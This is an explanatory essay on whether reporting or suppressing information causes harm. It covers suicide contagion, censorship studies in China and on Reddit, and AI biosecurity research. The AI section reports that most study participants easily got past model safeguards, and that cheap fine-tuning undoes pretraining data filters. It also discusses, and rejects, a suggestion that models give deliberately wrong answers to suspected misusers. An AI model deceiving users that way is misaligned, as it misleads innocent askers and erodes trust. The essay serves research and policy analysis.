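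Evidence from the rest of Austria slightly strengthens the case that the guidelines reduced suicides. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, report that suicides fell most clearly in regions where the media worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. A cause that affected the whole country equally would not produce this pattern, though cooperative regions may have differed in other ways.

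Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries on guidelines for reporting suicide. After guidelines came out, journalists were 33% more likely to leave out the method, 56% more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and 16% more likely to avoid reducing a death to a single cause. It was unclear whether reporting improved on the other ten recommendations they tested.

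Only three of the 15 studies counted suicides. Together they suggest a fall of 3%, but the confidence interval runs from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The Austrian study found the largest fall. The two Canadian studies were less encouraging, and Scotti Requena and colleagues think this may be because some Canadian journalists opposed the guidelines. The later Canadian study is also harder to interpret because its follow-up, from 2019 to 2021, included much of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pooled figure compares average rates before and after the guidelines, so a trend that was already under way could easily be mistaken for their effect.

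Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. That seems reasonable given what the guidelines ask for, but there is too little data on deaths to show it. Many of the same people work on both the guidelines and their evaluation. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler led the 2020 review, co-wrote the 2026 one and shared lead responsibility for the World Health Organization's current guidance. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an evaluation by outsiders would be valuable.

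South Korea offers weaker evidence in the guidelines' favour. *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)* found that suicides rose after the three deaths, especially among women and people aged 10 to 29. The rise was smaller than in studies done before version 3.0 of the country's reporting guidelines came into use. The guidelines may not explain the difference, because celebrities differ in their followings. Much of the material on internet portals, video sites and social networks also did not follow the guidelines.

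### Stories of coping

Media stories may also prevent suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until others remind him of alternatives. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* describes earlier work in Toronto by the same group, in which suicides rose in the weeks after widely read stories of death and fell after stories of survival. These opposite changes are hard to explain by a single cause that made newspapers write more about suicide in general. But editors may choose hopeful stories at calmer times, so the findings don't prove that the stories affected suicides.

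Some effects of hopeful stories are easier to observe. According to Scotti Requena and colleagues, an American song titled with a crisis line's phone number brought the line many more calls.

WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023) therefore advises journalists to report how people have coped with suicidal thoughts, correct common myths and always say where readers can find help. In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 at any hour, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention lists services in other countries. The guidance also tells journalists not to describe the method, identify the place, quote from a note or keep repeating the story.

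### Mass shootings and the killer's name

Contagion is harder to measure for mass killings because there are far fewer of them. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) used data on American incidents to fit a model in which each killing temporarily raises the chance of another. For mass killings with firearms, in which at least four people died, the increase lasted 13 days on average and each incident led to at least 0.30 new ones.

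If the true figure is 0.30, about 30% of these killings are imitations. Preventing one killing would also prevent about 0.43 later ones on average, because imitations are themselves imitated (0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on).

The model's evidence for imitation is how closely the incidents follow one another, but killings can cluster for other reasons. A season or a period of political tension, for example, might make several people violent in the same fortnight. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* examined coverage directly and found that more online reporting of one shooting was associated with later shootings, even after allowing for the order of events. Its measure covered only the most recent earlier shooting and left out social media. Online news and mass shootings have also both become more common over time, which could produce an association even if neither affected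 the other.

Some people think the problem is the fame that coverage gives a killer. No Notoriety, a campaign founded by the parents of a man killed in a Colorado cinema in 2012, asks journalists to use killers' names and pictures as little as possible, except while the police are still looking for them. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* supports this with the psychological argument that most ways of becoming famous take years of effort and usually fail, whereas a potential killer can learn from the media that violence brings attention quickly and almost certainly.

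The proposal to withhold killers' names rests on a theory about their motives and remains largely untested. It could deter only killers who want fame. If they made up a fifth of the total and anonymity deterred half of them, killings would fall by 10%. That would save lives but would be hard to detect because such killings are rare. The estimate by Towers and colleagues does not test the proposal, because it cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the rest of the story.

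Critics of the proposal point out that the public needs to know who the killer was to ask how that person got a gun and whether officials missed any warnings. Withholding the name can also lead to rumours, which may accuse someone innocent. Journalists can avoid most of these problems by giving the name once in a long investigation and keeping it out of headlines. The case for leaving out the killer's portrait and manifesto is stronger, since most readers learn little from them.

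### Product tampering and car thefts

In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking packaged painkillers that somebody had poisoned. The Food and Drug Administration counted about 270 suspected cases of product tampering in the following month, but judged only about 36 to be genuine. Frightened customers had started to notice odd-looking packages and blame ordinary illnesses on what they had bought. Counting every suspected case would overestimate imitation several times over, and even the 36 may include cases that nobody would have noticed a month earlier.

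Silence would have been dangerous in any case, because people had the product at home and needed to know not to take it. The publicity also led to tamper-evident packaging and, in 1983, a federal law against tampering. Journalists could warn the public by naming the product and explaining how to recognise a damaged package, without describing how the poisoner had worked.

The thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars that followed viral videos from 2021 allow a better comparison, because other makes serve as a control group. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that insurance claims for theft of the two makes rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023. Claims for other makes changed little, so a general rise in crime during the pandemic cannot be the main explanation.

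The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the videos. News reports and word of mouth also spread the idea, and some thieves would have discovered the weakness on their own. But the cars had lacked immobilisers for years before the thefts took off, which is good evidence that publicity mattered. Removing the videos early would probably have prevented some thefts. Once millions of people knew of the weakness, owners needed publicity too, so they would know to ask for the manufacturers' repair.

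### What happened after the *Pokémon* broadcast

If Yudkowsky was right that most of the children harmed by the flashing lights in the *Pokémon* broadcast of 16 December 1997 saw them in news reports, the case is a very clear example of coverage doing more harm than the original event. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* gives the same total as Yudkowsky for the number of children who went to hospital, 685.

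The known times make his claim about the news very unlikely. The writer Ben Radford wrote the account that LessWrong's readers found, in which 618 children had reached hospital by 7:30 pm. Asia Paranormal's *A personal message from Oregon Chang* (2012) reprints part of it. The first news report went out at 8 pm, according to a Japanese book quoted in Dogasu's Backpack's *"Cyber Soldier Porygon" Rumor Guide*. If these numbers are right and count the same kind of case, at most 67 of the 685 children, or about 10%, could have been reacting to the news.

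The count of 618 may not be reliable either. At 11 pm that night, the network that aired the episode was still reporting about 200 children in hospital. Its figure may have been out of date, or officials may have compiled the larger number later and writers may have given the wrong time for it.

It is doubtful that news replays made anyone ill, although Radford's account says they did. Dogasu's Backpack, a fan site, traces the claim to a Reuters story from December 1997 that gave no station, programme or number of victims. CNN and the BBC repeated this vague claim within about a day, so their reports aren't independent evidence. The Japanese bulletins that the site's author found showed the scene only as still pictures, and the network had refused to give other stations the footage. The author calls the rumour false, which goes slightly too far because some of the first evening's broadcasts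 have not survived online.

News of the Pokémon episode may also have made children ill by worrying them. More than 12,000 eventually reported feeling ill. Radford and Bartholomew (2001), in *Pokémon contagion*, argue that only a tiny fraction had epilepsy triggered by light, and that dramatic reports made many of the others anxious enough to develop symptoms. The children may instead have already had headaches and mentioned them only because adults had started asking. Science-Based Medicine's *how to approach psychogenic symptoms* says that most cases occurred during later viewings of the episode, after the story had spread. This account doesn't separate the effect of worry from the effect of seeing the flashes again, and a child could fall ill from worry without rewatching the episode.

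To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know when each child fell ill and what that child had watched beforehand. The totals of 685 and 12,000 do not include this information.

### Changing the report instead of suppressing it

Still pictures, unlike replays, let viewers learn about the *Pokémon* episode without seeing the flashes. Broadcasters later adopted limits on how quickly images may flash and how much of the screen they may fill. These limits did not require anyone to stop making cartoons or reporting on epilepsy. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* notes that seizures attributed to television became less common in Japan after the limits took effect.

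In most of these cases an editor can remove what encourages or enables imitation and keep what people need to know.

| Subject | What to leave out | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Method, place and note | The death, sources of help, how others have coped |
| Mass shootings | The killer's portrait and manifesto, and most uses of the name | The victims, the events and any missed warnings |
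| Product tampering | How the culprit did it | The product affected and the signs of damage |
| Car thefts | How the thieves did it | The models at risk and where to get the repair |
| Flashing images | The moving sequence | Still pictures and a warning |

Complete silence would prevent the benefits of coverage as well as the harms, and it is rarely possible. People will hear about a celebrity's death or a mass shooting whatever one newspaper does, and they may hear it from someone who includes every detail. A careful report at least gives them another source.

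The evidence doesn't rule out a benefit from simply publishing less. The Austrian campaign asked newspapers to minimise or stop their reporting as well as to change it, so nobody can tell which part of the request mattered. Scotti Requena and colleagues also cite a study of 14,638 Austrian articles in which large volumes of harmful reporting were associated with higher suicide rates. WHO's advice not to lead with suicide stories or repeat them is partly advice to publish less. A local editor who hears of a private person's suicide often has no strong reason to report it.

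## Experiments and natural experiments on banning information

A visible ban can lead more people to learn what editors meant to withhold, because people notice that someone is keeping something from them. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have counted readers before and after real bans by governments, libraries and websites.

### Wanting what someone has banned

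In the classic experiments, researchers promise people a recorded talk and then tell them that somebody has forbidden it. *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) did this with 194 psychology students in North Carolina. One talk argued that universities should never allow police on campus, a view most students rejected. The other favoured mixed dormitories, which most students liked. The supposed censor was either a campus YM-YWCA group, which the students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing organisation they disliked. Some students also heard that the censor had just spent two years studying the subject, which made it seem more expert.

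The students rated how much they wanted to hear the talk, from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little). Those who still expected to hear the dormitory talk gave it 10.5 on average. In seven of the eight versions of the ban, which covered both talks, students wanted to hear the talk more, with averages between 4.8 and 5.9. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has taken away.

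Banning the talk also changed students' opinions of the view it argued for, though nobody had heard it. On a similar scale, where 21 meant complete disagreement, students who knew of no ban gave the anti-police view an average rating of 16.4. Three of the four bans on that talk moved the average to about 11 or 12, close to neutral.

The exception occurred when the liked group that had studied the subject banned the anti-police talk. Students in that case wanted to hear the talk less than the control group did, and their opinions did not change significantly. People may therefore accept a ban if they trust the censor and already dislike the message.

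Two earlier experiments found the same basic reaction. In the second, from 1973, Worchel and Arnold told some participants that a group had banned the tape but they would hear it anyway. These participants sided with the group if they liked the group. Once nobody was threatening their freedom to listen, they seem to have treated the censor's view as advice. This suggests that a trusted moderator may persuade more people by warning them about information than by deleting it.

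Worchel and colleagues concluded that giving reasons would not help a censor, because students' reactions did not depend on how good they thought the reasons were. The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. The best reason any students were given was that the censor had not finished analysing its own study, and none were told that the talk might get someone killed. The researchers also treated each group of three to five students as one observation, so they had only six observations for each version of the ban.

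The students in the laboratory could also say they wanted the tape with little effort. They only had to circle a number, and none of them had to search for the tape.

### The Streisand effect and the bans nobody hears about

People call it the Streisand effect when an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because one of his 12,000 pictures documenting erosion of the Californian coast showed her house. People had downloaded that picture six times, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. In the month after the lawsuit became known, more than 420,000 people visited the site. The size of the effect is uncertain even in this best-known example, since *Censorship is Futile* (2014) puts the number of visitors at over a million.

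In April 2013 France's domestic intelligence agency threatened to arrest Rémi Mathis, a volunteer administrator of the French Wikipedia, unless he deleted an article about a military radio station. He deleted it, and a contributor in Switzerland soon restored it. The article received more than 120,000 views in one weekend and was briefly the most-read page on the French Wikipedia. The agency had little to gain even from a successful deletion, because most of the information came from a documentary that the French air force had helped make.

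Like LessWrong's ban on the basilisk, these cases are famous because the suppression failed, so they are a biased sample. Deletion can still reduce the audience on average if scandals are rare enough. Suppose a post would get 1,000 readers if a moderator left it alone, 100 after a quiet deletion, and 120,000 if the deletion became a scandal. A quiet deletion then prevents 900 readings, and a scandal adds 119,000. Deletion lowers the expected audience only if fewer than about one deletion in 133 causes a scandal. Routine removals on a large forum almost certainly cause scandals less often than that, but a secret service's threats to arrest a volunteer probably cause them more often.

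The damage may also be smaller than the number of readers suggests. Most people who looked up the radio station were presumably curious about the controversy, and few could have used the information to do harm.

#### Banned books

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by starting with a list of bans instead of a list of scandals. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) examines the 25 books that American schools and public libraries had banned most often. It compares library loans of these books with loans of similar books, using differences between states in when bans began. Loans of the banned books rose by 12% relative to the others. They rose by 11% even in states without a ban.

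The increase came entirely from books by less famous authors, and books that were widely discussed on Twitter gained more. The bans seem to have worked as advertising by making readers aware of the books. Readers could also still get the books easily, since each ban covered only a school district or a local library. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues caution that their results do not show what a national ban would do.

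Choosing the most-banned titles brings back some of the selection problem, because those bans are the most likely to make the news. In *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*, Spoon's team looked at banned books more generally and found little effect on Google searches or sales, either within states or nationally. Spoon suggests in a University of Colorado Boulder article that few people know about the bans because they weren't reading the books to begin with. The two findings are compatible, because if a few famous titles gain 12% and hundreds of obscure ones gain nothing, the average gain is close to zero.

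### When few people want to look

China's government blocks many foreign news sites, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. A virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through a computer abroad, can get around the block. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the effect of giving people a good VPN for free. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, of whom 331 already had such a tool. They randomly assigned the others to groups, gave 963 of them free access for 18 months, and recorded which foreign sites they visited.

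Access alone changed almost nothing. Of the students who received only the VPN, 55% activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service in the same way activated it within a week, so the way the VPN was offered doesn't explain its lower activation rate. About a quarter of those who activated the VPN hardly used it, and fewer than 5% of the active users read foreign news regularly. Multiplying these shares (0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05) suggests that the free VPN turned at most about 2% of students into regular readers.

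Chen and Yang also encouraged 650 of the students with access to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about the blocked sites and how differently those sites covered sensitive events, but reading did not increase. For the next two months they offered $2.50 for each correct answer to four quizzes, which students could answer from the front page of *The New York Times* in Chinese. Students began to read the site and continued after the payments stopped. By the end they knew more about censored events and trusted the government less, and about 23% of them paid to keep their VPN.

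The newsletters told students where to look but had no visible effect. This suggests that Yang's summary for the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look," is incomplete. Students apparently had to try the site before they valued it. This gives an editor some reassurance about attention hazards, because mentioning a source may not send uninterested people to it. But people already looking for a weapon would not need an incentive such as the quiz prize to visit a source.

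Knowledge also spread slowly from student to student. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculated that, at this rate, China's censorship could survive even if many more people had free access. But they could measure the spread only between roommates, and students may have told other friends.

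Fear does not seem to explain the low interest. Chen and Yang asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and 68.9% said they did not. They asked the other half in a way that hid each person's answer, and an estimated 69.7% did not. If students had been afraid to admit distrust, the second figure should have been clearly higher. Most of these students attended an elite university, though, and other people may be more cautious.

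The same students did once show something like reactance. In April 2016 the government blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, and the students who noticed the block spent significantly more time reading the magazine.

### Instagram, and the difference a habit makes

Many more people in China wanted Instagram than wanted foreign news. On 29 September 2014, a few days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) counted users who posted pictures tagged with a location in mainland China. The daily number in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who remained must have been using a VPN or something similar.

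Many of these users had only just installed a VPN. VPN Express rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. VPNs also gave them access to every other blocked site, and the rate of new Twitter sign-ups in China jumped by more than 600%, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. At first, these new Twitter users mostly followed entertainers and athletes. But views of blocked political articles on the Chinese Wikipedia also rose, including articles about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, which had the protests but no block, so the protests alone probably don't explain the increase in China.

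Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Fewer people saw Instagram, but more people saw other things that the government had successfully hidden for years. This differs from a Streisand effect, in which more people see the thing that someone tried to hide.

This is more consistent than it seems with the experiment in Beijing, where students with a free VPN ignored politics. A small minority was interested in politics in both cases, but the Instagram block led millions of people to get VPNs at once. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimate that 8 to 16 million people evaded the block to stay on Instagram. The blocked Wikipedia articles gained about 160,000 views on the first day, or one or two for every hundred of those people.

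Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects when censorship is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and they are unlikely to be punished for evading the censorship. By contrast, the Chinese government slowed Google down for about four years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have given users time to switch to Chinese alternatives.

#### Fear, friction and flooding

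Roberts, a political scientist, divides the methods of censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Censorship through fear makes people expect punishment for reading or writing something, and it can work without deleting anything. According to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, people became less likely to read articles on certain sensitive topics after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

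Friction makes information slower or harder to reach. The Open Technology Fund's examples are slowing down a website, hiding search results and removing individual posts. People can still find the information, but most give up or never realise it exists. Flooding buries information under distractions or propaganda, so readers spend their time on something else.

Friction is the method that editors share with governments. Editors can hardly use fear, and flooding a forum with rubbish would ruin it. A login page, an unlisted post and an application form for restricted data all make information harder to reach without destroying it.

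### Reddit's quarantines

Reddit, a website made up of thousands of forums, has tested friction on a large scale. When it quarantines a forum, the forum's posts disappear from search results and from the site's general pages. Visitors who go there directly see a warning and must choose to continue. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two quarantined forums. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist men's forum with over 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, a forum of over 750,000 Donald Trump supporters, in June 2019.

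The researchers used posts from the six months before each quarantine to predict what would have happened without it, and compared the prediction with posts from the following six months. They repeated the calculation for 100 similar forums for each quarantine, to check that they were not measuring a general change on Reddit.

Newcomers fell by 79.5% at r/TheRedPill and 58% at r/The_Donald. Users discussed both quarantines widely, but the publicity did not cause a surge in new members. The quarantines' effect may be smaller than these figures, because newcomers to the comparison forums also fell, by 41% on average in one set and 32% in the other. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think the quarantines probably caused some of that decline, since the forums shared many users. If the entire decline in the comparison forums would have happened anyway, the quarantines reduced newcomers by roughly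 65–70% at r/TheRedPill and 30–40% at r/The_Donald.

Existing members reacted less consistently. Posting fell by 52% at r/TheRedPill but rose by about 4% at r/The_Donald, which was within the normal range for similar forums. The researchers found no significant change in how often members used misogynistic words at r/TheRedPill or racist words at r/The_Donald. The quarantines seem only to have kept other people away, although Reddit had hoped they would make members reconsider their behaviour.

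There is less evidence on migration. Few of the 200 comparison forums gained newcomers or posts, so members do not seem to have moved in large numbers to similar forums on Reddit. The moderators of r/TheRedPill did not officially ask members to leave Reddit. A moderator of r/The_Donald advertised an outside website in November 2019, but the number of newcomers had already fallen by then. The researchers did not follow individual members to other websites, so some may have left Reddit without appearing in the results. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), a later study of r/The_Donald, points out that a measure can do good inside a forum and harm elsewhere.

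Outright bans push members out more directly. After Reddit banned the racist forum r/CoonTown in 2015, many of its users moved to r/The_Donald and more than doubled their posting there. A forum with its own website can also come back. In September 2022 the security company Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, from attacks meant to knock it offline. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits to its main addresses doubled. The surge lasted only a few days, but the forum recovered.

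### What the successful bans had in common

The table compares the cases on the points that seem to have mattered.

| Case | Demand beforehand | How noticeable the ban was | Effort to get around it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign news in China | Low | Old and routine for most sites | A VPN | Very few read it, even with a free VPN |
| Instagram in China | Millions of users | Sudden | A VPN | Use halved, but other blocked sites gained |
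| Quarantined Reddit forums | High among members, lower among outsiders | Widely discussed | The exact address and an extra click | Fewer newcomers, mixed effect on members |
| The 25 most-banned books | Low for lesser-known authors | In the news and on Twitter | Another library or a shop | Loans rose by 12% |
| French radio station article | Probably low | A threat of arrest, then news reports | None once restored | Over 120,000 views in a weekend |

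Obscure material is the easiest to suppress if the ban stays quiet, but it is also the most likely to gain if the ban causes a scandal. Few people knew about the radio station or the lesser-known authors, so publicity could create a lot of new interest. Instagram's users already knew about it, so news of the block could not create much.

A routine removal gives people less to talk about. Most students had stopped thinking about foreign news sites, which had been unavailable for years, whereas the block on *The Economist* was news. Similarly, removing every post of a certain kind under a well-known rule gives people less to discuss than a special ban on one named topic, which prompts people to ask what is different about it.

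A small obstacle often deters people who are only slightly interested. At r/The_Donald, an extra click and a missing search result probably kept away many potential newcomers. Larger obstacles can backfire when people badly want what they block, because people learn ways around them that also work on other blocked material. Millions of people learned to use a VPN to keep in touch with their friends, though few will do so to read one unfamiliar newspaper.

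The last condition is that nobody feels wronged. Instagram's users had lost something they used every day, and Wikipedia's volunteers saw a colleague under threat. Members of Reddit's quarantined forums were angry too, but they could still enter the forums, which may have made them less determined to rebuild them elsewhere. The two quarantines reduced the number of newcomers despite the anger and publicity, so suppression can work without meeting every condition. The five cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition matters.

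### From political news to technical hazards

Evidence about political censorship is useful to an editor mostly for predicting how casual readers will behave. It suggests that most of them will not look for information they cannot easily see, and that a modest barrier will stop many of those who do look. This is useful when the harm comes from imitation, as with a dangerous dare, because the people who get hurt are casual viewers.

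This evidence applies much less to someone determined to build a weapon. In Beijing, 18% of the students had obtained a VPN before the experiment began, so the block had failed to stop them. A would-be attacker is more like those students than the ones who ignored a free offer.

Suppose a dangerous document attracts 100,000 casual readers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, and 100 determined readers, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. The expected number of misusers is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. A barrier that stops 80% of the casual readers but only 10% of the determined ones reduces this to 0.02 + 0.9 = 0.92. It cuts the audience by about 80% but expected misuse by only 16%. Vetting readers in a restricted channel is valuable because it is meant to stop the determined ones.

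The studies also measure a different outcome from the misuse of technical information. A person who reads a banned opinion may change their mind at once, but someone who reads about a pathogen still needs a laboratory, and a half-remembered protocol may be useless. The finding from experiments that people move towards a banned view has no clear equivalent for a technical recipe, because a recipe is not a view. Banning a recipe could still make people more curious about it.

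Gateway effects may also take much less effort from readers on the open internet than in China, because they can just try another site. If a chemistry forum suddenly bans a popular subject, its members may move to a forum with no safety rules, where they will also find material the first forum had always kept out. Giving members notice and a safer place to continue the permitted part of the discussion should reduce that risk, much as China's gradual restriction of Google may have reduced demand for VPNs.

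## AI models: does withholding knowledge still matter?

Small obstacles protect information because most people won't work hard to get past them. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can do much of that work for them. It can combine facts from many sources and explain them to someone who couldn't understand the originals. If ten websites carry a dangerous fact and an editor deletes it from one, a model may still supply it from the other nine. AI developers now make editorial decisions too, since they choose what a model learns and which questions it will answer.

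AI models retain part of the text they are trained on, and many can also search the web when someone asks a question. Deleting a page stops a model from finding that copy in a search, but does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

Developers first tried withholding a whole model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote more convincing prose than earlier programs, and held back the full version for fear of fake news, spam and impersonation. It released progressively larger versions over the next nine months. In August two graduate students published their own reconstruction of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It kept GPT-3, the much stronger successor from 2020, on its own servers, where it could monitor how people used it. The worry in 2019 was mostly about the volume of text a model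 could produce, and dangerous knowledge became a serious concern only later, as models began to do well on expert science tests.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much models help people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The novices worked on eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, while a comparison group had the internet but no AI.

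Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose about three and a half times.) Since the comparison group could search the same public internet, the gain must have come largely from help with finding, combining and understanding information, which readers used to have to do themselves when facts were scattered. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

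On a molecular biology test, novices using the models scored 25%, while the models alone scored 49%, so the novices did not get everything they could from them. People who learn to use the models better may therefore gain more, even if the models do not improve.

The group with AI did no better on one set of tasks, scoring 53% on a long virology problem against 58% for the group without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper on which the problem was based, and they suggest that this turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, a model would have helped mainly by finding the right paper, and a person who already had it needed the model much less. The result is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

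The study has other limits. Only ten people, none with a science background, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who could program, did the coding tasks. All of them knew whether they had AI, and answering test questions correctly doesn't show that someone could make a weapon.

Safeguards seem to have made little difference. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter a misuser better than a refusal, because a person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Giving false answers would be a bad policy for a public model, because a doctor or student who asked an innocent question might act on one, and users who heard of the practice would have reason to doubt all the model's other answers.

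### Novices in a laboratory

Biology also takes practical skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination and seeing when they are unhealthy. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with such work in a laboratory from June to August 2025. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had been short or had involved ten people at most. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted five tasks that modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in laboratory safety and, before the trial, in how to use AI.

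The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

There were too few successes to show that AI was useless. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 27% and 12%.

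The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

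Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced. Some of the trouble also came from the models' written advice, which often suggested the wrong sequences or materials in a DNA assembly task.

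The two studies are compatible. Models gave a large advantage on written problems and a smaller, uncertain one in the laboratory. The need for practical skill therefore gives the public some protection whatever an editor publishes, because written protocols convey little of that skill. A video that demonstrates a rare technique may deserve more caution than a text that describes it. The laboratory trial did not test whether novices could get materials or set up a laboratory, because the researchers provided both.

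This protection may not last. The models in both studies date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst a leading model could do.

### Publishing the evidence

A study showing that AI lets novices match experts may encourage an attacker to try using it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper creates this kind of attention hazard. They published it because governments and developers can't prepare for a change that researchers hide from them, and they left out details that would help someone act on it. Hong and colleagues asked a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to weigh the risks of publishing their trial, and the board authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders had seats on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI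 companies.

Leaving out the details makes the results harder to check. Readers learn that novices scored 41% on a test about human pathogens, but have to trust the researchers about how closely its questions resemble the problems an attacker would face. AI companies also run their own trials, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to report. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found that AI gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons, a finding that contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

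### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Refusing dangerous requests works only while a developer keeps the model on its own servers, because anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Safeguards added after training have usually been easy to remove from such models, so several developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of them from the start.

Evo 2 is an open model trained on about nine trillion units of DNA from all forms of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model's predictions about mutations in human viruses were then unrelated to laboratory measurements, but it still did about as well as the best comparable models on human and bacterial proteins. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein-design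 model, also removed data on viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

Nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been at predicting viral mutations with the missing data, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. For another type of protein model, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matching versions with and without viral proteins, at five sizes, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Larger unfiltered models were much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models improved 99% as much with size on other proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%.

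Most of the loss in ability involved a single family of viruses. For some other families, the filter barely changed the models' performance, probably because the unfiltered models were also poor at those.

The loss was also easy to reverse. Anyone with the missing data could train the ability back into even the largest model for less than $80 of computing. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that Evo 2's data exclusion was also only partly durable. More encouragingly, Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a particular virus family to perform well on it and learned little about it from other families. Controls on new data, like the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, could therefore work even though filters on public data do not hold for long.

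#### Filtering ordinary text

Filtering is harder with ordinary text, because a dangerous fact can appear in a textbook, a news story or a forum post. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list based on biology papers. This removed 8–9% of all documents. A less strict version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list would have excluded.

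The filtered models scored much lower on two tests of subjects related to biological weapons, and no better than chance on the harder one. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards did.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had a suitable collection of texts. Making the collection is much more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues report that the texts and test questions used in this research cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect a truly dangerous collection to be harder to assemble. An editor who declines to publish a well-organised, expert-checked compilation may therefore be withholding something scarce, even if every fact in it is public.

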